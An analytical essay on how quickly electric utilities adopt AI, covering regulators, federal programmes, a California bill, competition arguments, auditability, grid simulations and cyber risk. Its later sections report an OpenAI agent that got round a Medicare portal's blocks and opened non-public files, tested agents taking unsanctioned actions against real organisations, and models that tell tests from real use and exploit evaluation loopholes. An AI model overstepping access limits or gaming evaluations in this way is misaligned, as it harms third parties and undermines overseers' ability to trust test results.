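Pressure to hold down bills has more mixed effects. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt after one of its lines started the deadliest fire in California's history. It now wants to spend $45 million on round-the-clock monitoring for outages and wildfires, using 5.5 million meters, 600 infrared cameras and 1,600 weather stations with AI forecasts. That is about $8 per meter, but Colman reports that state regulators have resisted the cost. Andrew Abranches, the company's vice-president for wildfire mitigation, said,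 "We'll just deploy it at a slower pace."

Ann Rendahl, a Washington commissioner and president of the national association of state regulators, accepts that a constrained grid should get the most out of its equipment, but asks "how much can customers bear at the moment?" A study Colman cites found that the cost of refurbishing and replacing poles and wires was the main cause of rising electricity prices between 2019 and 2024. A regulator who has already approved those costs may refuse software meant to reduce later ones, because customers pay for the software before they see any savings.

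There is little evidence for vendors' complaint that regulators routinely refuse such spending. The three refusals Colman describes are from North Carolina and Hawaii in 2018 and Illinois in 2020. They involved voltage software, software for small local grids and cloud computing, and all came before the present surge in demand. In the more recent Pacific Gas & Electric dispute, the company expects to go ahead more slowly.

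Regulators' attention to bills can also help sell AI. Mishal Thadani, whose firm Rhizome sells AI models of climate risk, told Colman that most of his new business comes from utilities facing "much more diligent" regulators, who now ask for a numerical comparison of risks and costs. Maine and Virginia require regulators to consider alternatives to new wires before committing to expensive construction. A model that shows which poles can safely wait another five years is advisory and fairly cheap, and it helps a utility produce the evidence regulators ask for.

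### What governments are asking for

On 22 July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. The administration says the programme has more than $5 billion in commitments across more than 15 agencies, according to POWER Magazine. One of the programme's stated challenges is to use AI to plan electricity demand and supply better and make reliable power cheaper.

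At the launch, Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said that studies of data-centre connections that take months or years could run "literally in minutes", with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. His teams have trained models on voltages, power flows and frequency in many conditions. The models learn how these quantities depend on the layout of the grid, then estimate the result of a new scenario without solving the physical equations from the beginning. Hamann was describing his own teams' work, and POWER Magazine reports no independent test of his claim. A test would have to measure accuracy as well as speed, especially for the rare failures on which connection studies depend.

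Even a true thousandfold speed-up might not shorten a connection much. If computing takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/s

Suppose a connection takes 24 months and computing accounts for a fifth of that. Making the computing 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000) would cut the total to about 19 months. If computing accounted for four fifths of the time, the same speedup would cut the total to about 5 months. The rest of the time goes to collecting data, negotiating who pays, obtaining permits and waiting for transformers. Participants in the Stanford meeting named permitting and equipment supply among the processes that can't keep up with demand, which suggests that computing's share of the time, f, is often small.

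Another Genesis project would bring AI closer to the equipment. Siemens Energy, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission are working on topology control, which means switching parts of the grid in or out to relieve congested lines. In the design Siemens Energy describes, the AI would generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. An operator would review each recommendation before anyone acted on it. This is approved action, which is less autonomous than the project's title, "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", suggests. In its first phase, the project will produce an open-source prototype and test it against traditional methods.

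POWER Magazine notes that nearly every award is for this kind of early work, to test whether an approach deserves more investment. The department has therefore paid for trials of AI near the control room, which is far from requiring anyone to use it there. Money for equipment may have a quicker effect. Colman describes a separate $1.9 billion grant programme to get more capacity out of existing transmission, and at least one software company has applied for some of the money.

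FERC has pressed grid operators more directly. On 18 June 2026 it told the six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect large customers, according to BriefGlance's *FERC's Grid Gambit* (2026). An industry statement carried by TMCnet (2026) welcomed a requirement that operators evaluate grid-enhancing technologies, and claimed that the grid runs at only about half its capacity in most hours. The following month FERC (2026) held a two-day conference on these technologies, load forecasting and better software. Before the conference, Commissioner David Rosner wrote in an open letter to participants that utilities may need software to study grid-enhancing technologies accurately when connecting large customers, and to convey the results "rapidly, clearly, and transparently" (quoted in GridLab, 2026). Rosner (2026) asked companies that had built such software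 to submit their research and experience to the commission, but did not offer to waive the need for evidence in favour of faster tools.

A California bill would have added to the friction. SB 1011, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in February 2026, would have required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk" automated system at an electric or gas utility. The category included software that issues switching actions or changes settings in a control room. Utilities would also have had to run each system in a staging mode for 18 months, with people checking all its changes, before using it in operations. Unions representing utility workers sponsored the bill.

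The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) found that the definition would also cover automatic reclosers, which cut power to a faulty line and restore it if the fault was temporary, and valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. These devices use fixed rules and must act before a person could approve anything. An association of municipal utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated systems. An amended version would instead have required the state's utility regulator to set standards for AI, including human review in certain operations, according to California Legislature's *Energy*. On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The bill's failure means that no new state law will stop a Californian utility from dropping human approval. It doesn't show that demand has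 overridden caution, because the proposal was badly drafted and California had no such requirement to begin with.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, prefers guidance. Its *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (August 2026) favours decisions that people lead and AI assists. It concluded from discussions about how companies choose their investments that successful adoption is "not about creating autonomous decision-makers".

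### AI that helps to install itself

The hardest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the last of the four pressures. Language models can write the integration code and documents that made earlier projects expensive.

Utilities have begun to use them this way. At an August 2026 discussion with panellists from ERCOT, Duke Energy and Austin Energy, the uses mentioned included software development, drafting replies to companies seeking to connect to the grid, and automatically creating APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Some were in production and others were only ideas (Utility Analytics Institute's *Operationalizing Gen AI* (2026)). Diablo Canyon's document search tool also helps staff compile information for federal regulatory filings, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Marc Spieler of Nvidia told Utility Dive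 that a generative model loaded with a utility's past cases could supply data and precedents for rate-case filings.

None of these accounts includes a measured saving in time or money. Spieler's company sells the chips that such models run on, and he describes what the models can do, not what a utility has done with them. A useful measurement would compare the hours engineers spent on similar integration projects with and without AI, including time correcting its mistakes. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

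If the saving is real, it could weaken more than one cause of delay. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a custom integration from $10 million to $2 million. The utility has $8 million less at risk of disallowance, and may be able to pay for the work from its existing budget without waiting for the next rate case. But a cheaper project adds less to the rate base, so a manager would have less reason to pursue it, even though it would be easier to approve.

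Even the organisations furthest along still seem to have trouble with the ordinary work of adopting AI. Of the 11 people who answered a poll at the August discussion, nine said they were running pilots and only two had gone further. Four named governance and risk as the biggest obstacle, three named staff adoption and two named the state of their data. Eleven volunteers from an audience of about 40 can't represent the industry, but they were probably more advanced than most, because they had come to a meeting about moving beyond pilots. AI could plausibly help with the data, but it is harder to see how it would decide who is accountable when a model gets something wrong.

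### Does competition force the handover?

Some writers on AI risk make the more general argument that competition will force organisations to hand over decisions to AI. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that companies and armies that give AI more autonomy will outperform those that keep people in charge, and that the cautious will have to follow or disappear. He bases this on the idea that natural selection works on anything, living or not, that meets three conditions: there is variation, successful variants persist, and some variants spread more than others because of their traits.

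Utilities meet two of the conditions, since they use AI in different ways and copy practices from one another. They mostly don't meet the third. If a utility in Ohio lets a model run its substations and cuts costs by 5%, it doesn't win any households from its neighbour, whose customers can't leave. The neighbour's regulator might ask why its costs are higher, but a company can survive years of such questions.

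The firms that deal with a monopoly grid operator face more competition than it does. Owners of power stations compete in wholesale markets, where AI software already helps to schedule when to buy and sell, according to Colman. A trader who waits for a person to approve each bid may lose money to one who doesn't. Battery companies also compete for customers. If these firms act faster, a grid operator has less time to respond and might come under pressure to automate, even though it has no competitor. A similar problem arose in RAND's simulations, where grid operators without AI struggled to interpret the actions of those with it.

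A monopoly can also have its own reason to cut staff, since it keeps the savings until the next rate case. Filling one control-room desk around the clock takes about five people. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, including benefits, automating the desk would save $1 million a year, or $3 million if the next rate case were three years away. But three days of maximum fines under the reliability standards, at $1 million a day, would cancel the three-year saving. This example suggests why a monopoly is more likely to replace people who read drone photographs than people who operate switches.

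*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and voters. As AI replaces people in one role after another, these institutions would need human cooperation less, and people would lose influence over them. In the paper's account, competition speeds this up, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

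This argument fits a regulated monopoly better than Hendrycks's does, because it holds even if no rival threatens the company. A utility could introduce an AI adviser, find that it was usually right, let operators approve its proposals in batches, and stop training new operators to plan switching by hand. After ten years it might be unable to go back. But Kulveit and colleagues also assume that nobody with authority has a strong reason to interrupt the process. A utility needs a commission's permission to recover its costs, and the commissioners, or the governor who appoints them, answer to voters who notice outages. That protection weakens if the commission comes to rely on the same models to judge what the utility tells it.

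### Outputs that nobody can audit

Reporting from October 2026 suggests a more practical obstacle still holds utilities back. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, finds that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first, but that wider use is limited because some outputs are uneven and some can't be audited. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

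A utility that can't reconstruct how it made a decision has trouble defending it in a prudence review or a reliability audit, where citing a model's recommendation isn't enough. Utility managers on a panel in 2026 also wanted an explanation of how AI identifies a defect before basing operational decisions on it, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* (2026).

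The expert's complaint is partly about recording what a model read and did, which is ordinary engineering. A utility can store the input, the model version, the output and the approver's name, and the California bill would have required such a log. The complaint is also about explaining why the model produced that output, which is much harder. An opinion post on Energy Central, a website for people in the power industry, argues that large language models can never be definitively audited or repaired, because they are too complex for anyone to trace a fault to its cause, and that an AI agent should therefore never control a system.

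Utilities can rely on things they can't fully explain. They already rely on operators, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and manage the risk with training, tests and limits on what each person may do. But an operator, unlike a model, can testify about a decision and lose the job over it. A person's test results are also more likely to still apply next month, because a supplier may have replaced the model by then. Better logs could make it easier to account for a model's decisions within a few years, but would remove only part of the obstacle. The rest will matter most for emergency control, where a utility can't make up for the missing explanation with a long record of good results.

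### What an override would look like

The first sign that demand and money were overcoming caution might be faster approvals, such as a commission approving a learned controller in two months instead of its usual ten. A stronger sign would be a commission that also accepted less evidence than it used to, because faster approval alone could mean only that AI was helping staff read the evidence. FERC's orders of June 2026 don't show either change, because they concern connecting large customers, not approving control software.

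Utilities could also remove human sign-off, which some in the industry already describe as temporary. The Utility Analytics Institute calls human review a "bridge between experimentation and automation". One of its panellists described a tool for field crews whose users could "initially" accept or reject its recommendations, and said their resistance faded as it took over a tedious task. That tool organised work, where a bad suggestion wastes a few hours. If operators in the Siemens Energy project went from reviewing each switching option to only watching, that would be the clearest sign yet that the friction was being overridden. Human review could also end in practice without any announcement, which would show up in logs if operators were approving 999 of every 1,000 proposals within a few seconds of seeing them.

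The last sign would be a regulator letting a utility charge customers for a control-room model it had never tried. The dispute over Pacific Gas & Electric's $45 million suggests regulators are still far from this, even for monitoring. Federal grants could make approval easier, as they did for at least one smart-grid project after 2009.

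## Does slow adoption make the public safer?

Suppose slow adoption keeps learned models out of most control rooms for another twenty years. This makes the public safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes or leaves in place. Even if AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a utility that deploys no AI avoids only the accidents its own deployments could cause. AI deployed by others can still harm the utility and its customers.

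### Harms that delay can reduce

A late adopter benefits because other companies make the first mistakes. If a few utilities run a machine-learning controller for several years before the rest, the errors that appear only in use affect a few grids, and engineers can correct them or reject the product. Utilities that never built supercritical boilers benefited this way. According to a column in RTO Insider, a trade publication, the industry should define "reliable AI" before wider use, or utilities risk "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism", meaning that the same input might not produce the same output each time.

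Slow adoption doesn't ensure that a technology is tested, however, as the long rollout of advanced meters showed. Tests may also be becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities. Their finding concerns general-purpose models, not a small program that adjusts voltage, but it means that a language model's good record in a simulator is weaker evidence than the same record would be for a protective relay.

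Slow adoption also limits how many utilities share a flaw when it is discovered. Suppose a tenth of utilities use a controller with a hidden fault that takes three years to surface. At the slower speed of meter adoption, 0.17 a year, about 16% of utilities would have the controller when the fault surfaced. The share would be 26% at the faster speed of 0.39, and 38% at the speed of hospital records. This protection is temporary, because utilities that buy slowly can still all end up with the same supplier, and a faulty update can then reach every copy in one night.

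The argument about operators' skills is based more on reasoning than on measurement. An operator who plans 200 switching jobs a year stays in practice. If a model plans 190 of them and leaves the operator only the ten it can't solve, the operator faces the hardest jobs with little recent practice. A utility that adopts later keeps experienced staff for longer and can more easily turn the model off. But waiting only postpones the problem unless the utility uses the time to design drills in which operators work without the model.

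AI also gives attackers a new target, as RAND points out, and they can't deceive or disable a learned controller at a utility that doesn't have one. Old equipment and software have a similar advantage only if they aren't connected to a network.

### Grids where only some operators use AI

RAND found that a simulated grid performed worse as more operators used AI. This seems to count against slow adoption, which means a long period in which only some operators use AI, but the model behind the finding suggests a different lesson.

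Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, treat the grid as a game between generators and load aggregators, companies that supply power to groups of consumers. Generators try to keep their costs down, and aggregators earn more by serving more demand. Both pay a heavy penalty if supply and demand don't match. The payoff to generator i is

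uᵢ = −(αᵢPᵢ² + βᵢPᵢ) − λ|M|

Here Pᵢ is the power it produces, and αᵢ and βᵢ determine its costs. M is the mismatch between the power generated and the power used or lost, and λ is large enough that nobody can ignore it. At each step the simulation picks one operator at random. Unless a communications fault has cut it off, that operator chooses how much to generate or consume, and the probability that it chooses action a is

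Pr(a) = e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(a′))

where the sum covers every action the operator can consider. A higher T makes the best action more likely, but there is always some chance of a bad one.

Operators with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to what they were already doing. The researchers assumed that people can't evaluate every option and prefer to avoid large swings. They gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators on each side, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. They scored the whole grid by adding up everyone's benefits and costs, and the best possible score was close to zero.

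| Operators who can consider every action | What happened | Approximate final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Settled at a stable but mediocre level | −970,000 |
| One or three on each side | Improved steadily and stayed near the best outcome | −15,000 to −16,000 |
| Larger numbers | More and more runs slid towards a poor outcome | −4,500,000 at the poor outcome |

Tapia and colleagues conclude that the grid reaches its best outcome only while operators with AI are a minority, but they are inconsistent about whether three or six on each side was the stable case. The threshold is therefore inexact, and there may not be a sharp one. Suppose an operator with AI makes a wild move once in 1,000 turns. If such operators take a quarter of the turns, the chance of at least one wild move in 1,000 turns is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. If they take every turn, it is 63%. The risk rises steadily as their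 share of the turns grows.

Operators in the model don't interpret one another's moves, although RAND, in its account for general readers, partly blames confusion among those without AI. Tapia and colleagues describe the operators without AI as a buffer, whose mistakes were small and easy for others to correct. A wild move by an operator with AI could be too large for its neighbours to offset. The researchers also ran a version of the original model, in which every operator had the full range of choices, and many of those runs ended at the poor outcome too. This means that the mixture of old and new methods didn't cause the problem and that rushing to universal adoption wouldn't have solved it.

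The simulations therefore give some support to keeping adoption partial, and more to limiting how large a change any AI can make. When no operator could make a large change, the grid was stable but lost most of the benefit. This lesson is tentative because the operators with AI had more choices but no better judgement. The researchers separately tested a stronger tendency to pick the best action, faster decisions and more reliable communications, and saw no similar decline. An AI with more choices and better judgement might do well. The working paper has had no formal peer review, and its model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which turn local errors into blackouts.

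### Harms that reach organisations without AI

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

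Services Australia, the agency responsible, had not adopted this agent. Whatever caution it had about AI gave it no protection, and an outdated portal it had not yet replaced gave the agent an opening. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI sent the news to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

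Because the case involved a health statistics website, it is little evidence of how easily an agent could enter a utility's control system. It does show that an agent can cause trouble for an organisation that nobody meant to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July, when agents that were supposed to attack only simulated networks also acted against real people and organisations. AISI called this behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

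Deliberate attackers are a greater worry. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The model also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is more relevant to utilities. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate on it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

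Both networks were easier targets than a well-run utility because the model started with network access, nobody was defending them, and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Other evidence suggests that defenders still have a chance to notice attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre finds current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on realistic networks, found that they varied a lot between runs, struggled with long attacks and left warning signs.

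The largest disasters also remain hard to cause. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as many person-days without power as the largest grid cyberattack on record caused. GovAI finds that attackers are limited mainly by their ability to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, not by any single technical step. An attack causing $10 billion of damage looks much easier, and even that would exceed the roughly $6 billion in losses from the 2003 blackout.

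A utility that refuses to use AI doesn't change any of these risks, except where refusing gives attackers one fewer target. Protection has to come partly from rules for developers. In November 2026, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. The government promised mandatory safety standards for AI developers and a new regulator, and the review also recommended deadlines for reporting breaches, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The rest of the protection has to come from better defences, which a slow organisation may also be slow to adopt.

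### Slow updates and slow defences

When a supplier discovers a flaw in its software, it releases a fix that each customer has to install. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then look for customers who haven't installed it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics. He was arguing for new laws, and the figure needs independent confirmation.

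The claim would still matter if it were badly wrong. Suppose a utility installs updates every 90 days, so that a fix waits 45 days on average. If attackers need two and a half years to exploit the flaw, the utility always installs the fix in time. If they need ten hours, it is exposed for almost the whole 45 days. Even if they need ten days, the average exposure is about 36 days. An update schedule that was adequate therefore becomes dangerous as attackers get faster.

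Installing every fix immediately is risky for a control system because a faulty update can stop equipment from working. NERC requires checks partly for this reason. But those checks were designed when attackers moved slowly, and a utility that treats an urgent security fix like any other change now takes a larger risk than it used to.

Rules can also keep defenders from using the best tools. The most capable models mostly run in their developers' cloud. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, the federal energy laboratory formerly called NREL, states that NERC's security standards currently allow "no cloud service". ERCOT was less absolute in the account described earlier, saying that some definitions may have to change. Either way, an attacker can rent or download a model today, while a grid operator may need legal advice before using the same model on its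 protected systems. NLR is working towards a language model for grid operations that would run on a company's own premises or even on a laptop, though it would probably be weaker than the best models in the cloud.

In 2025 researchers proposed narrowing this gap through differential access, a policy of giving people who defend networks better access to AI's cyber capabilities than attackers can get. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, offer medium-risk ones to vetted defenders, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few. The researchers complained that developers often decide on access by asking how criminals could misuse a capability, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone doesn't keep the capability from attackers for long, since they may steal a model, build their own or wait for an open one.

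AISI found that a recent model that anyone can download was only 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025. A delay of that length helps a software company that can fix its product in a week much more than it helps a utility that has to wait for a rate case.

The parts of the proposal most useful to utilities may therefore be those that require little work from them. In one scheme, a trusted operator such as a government would keep tight control of a powerful model and use it to attack other organisations' systems with their permission, then report the weaknesses. In another, developers would work with a small group of companies whose software many others depend on. A small water company might have nobody able to run an advanced model safely, but it could act on a list of ten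 weaknesses or install a fix prepared by its supplier.

Developers have since taken steps in this direction. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview in spring 2026. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival labs and companies. Such an alliance can protect utilities indirectly by finding flaws in products they use. Britain's cyber security centre has published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems.

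Utilities' own progress is harder to measure, since none of the survey results described earlier shows how many of them use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. A ban on AI can leave staff using it without protection. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found unapproved tools at nearly every organisation they studied. So a utility could be slow to update its software and adopt defences, the two delays that hurt it most, while its staff take up chatbots as fast as anyone else.

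### Does delay store up change?

Another argument against delay is that AI keeps improving while a utility waits, so a late adopter has to absorb more change at once. Suppose a utility's regulator approves a three-year rate plan, and the utility can't fund a new AI project until the next one. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, it grows over the plan by a factor of

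2^(36/d)

Over three years, the length of task AI can complete would grow by a factor of 512 if it doubled every 4 months, but about 35 if it doubled every 7 months. Published estimates cover much of this range. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the three-year growth factor about ninefold, from about 23 to about 202.

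AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Tasks 35 times as long would take an expert a little over nine hours, and tasks 512 times as long would take about 137 hours, or more than three working weeks. A utility might plan for a tool that can check a configuration file and, three years later, receive one that can redesign the network.

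This is an illustration, not a forecast. Current measurements are unreliable for the best models, because those models can already do nearly all the test tasks. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they don't measure its upper limit. A model that can handle a task 512 times as long is also not 512 times as useful to a utility, or 512 times as dangerous.

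At a doubling every 4 months, a utility that revises its tools each year faces an eightfold change three times in three years, while one that waits three years faces the same total change, 512-fold, all at once. Smaller steps leave more chances to notice a mistake. The yearly adopter can rewrite a procedure, see how operators cope and adjust before the next step. The company that waits has to revise its training, tests and security rules together, for a tool none of its staff have used.

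But late adopters can also learn from other companies. They can hire people who have done the job before, copy procedures that worked and avoid suppliers that failed. A large jump in capability also doesn't require a large jump in authority. A utility can buy a very capable model in its first year and limit it to giving advice until operators understand how it behaves.

How much a late adopter can learn depends on what early adopters disclose and on whether the product is still the same. PJM published an account of the projects it abandoned, but few companies do this. A record of a boiler's failures remains useful for decades because the design stays the same, but an AI supplier may have replaced its model three times before the last utility buys it. Lessons about organisation, such as who should review an alert or how to keep operators in practice, would stay useful longer than a measured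 error rate. Utilities also learn nothing by waiting if they all wait for each other's results.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also harm people by withholding something that works. One of the few estimates of the benefit comes from RAND's model of a cold week in Europe, in which AI building controls cut average costs by about 10%. But using AI to control wind turbines automatically saved almost nothing in the same study, so a grid that delayed adopting it would have lost very little.

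The model doesn't show how many outages or fires earlier use of AI would have prevented. Researchers can't observe prevented fires, so they would have to compare similar areas with and without the technology. A gradual rollout is a good opportunity to do this. If Pacific Gas & Electric introduces its fire monitoring over several years, it could choose at random which of several equally risky districts get it first, then compare outages and ignitions. If the monitoring works, though, the districts that get it last will have gone longer without its protection.

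Without such evidence, a calculation can still show what the answer depends on. Suppose a blackout would cost $6 billion, like the one in 2003, and an AI tool would lower the annual chance of such a blackout by one percentage point. The tool's expected benefit is $60 million a year, so waiting three years costs $180 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if it would avoid more than a 3% chance of the tool causing a blackout of the same size, since 3% of $6 billion is also $180 million.

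The one percentage point is invented, but the comparison shows why the level of use matters so much. A model that ranks trees by how likely they are to fall on a line can hardly cause a blackout by itself, provided crews keep up their normal inspections. Waiting three years for it would probably do more harm than good. A 3% risk is much more plausible for a learned controller that can disconnect power stations in an emergency, because its builders would have very few real emergencies with which to show that the risk was lower. Waiting is reasonable for the controller, as long as engineers use the time to run it alongside the existing system, without letting it act, and compare its decisions with what operators did.
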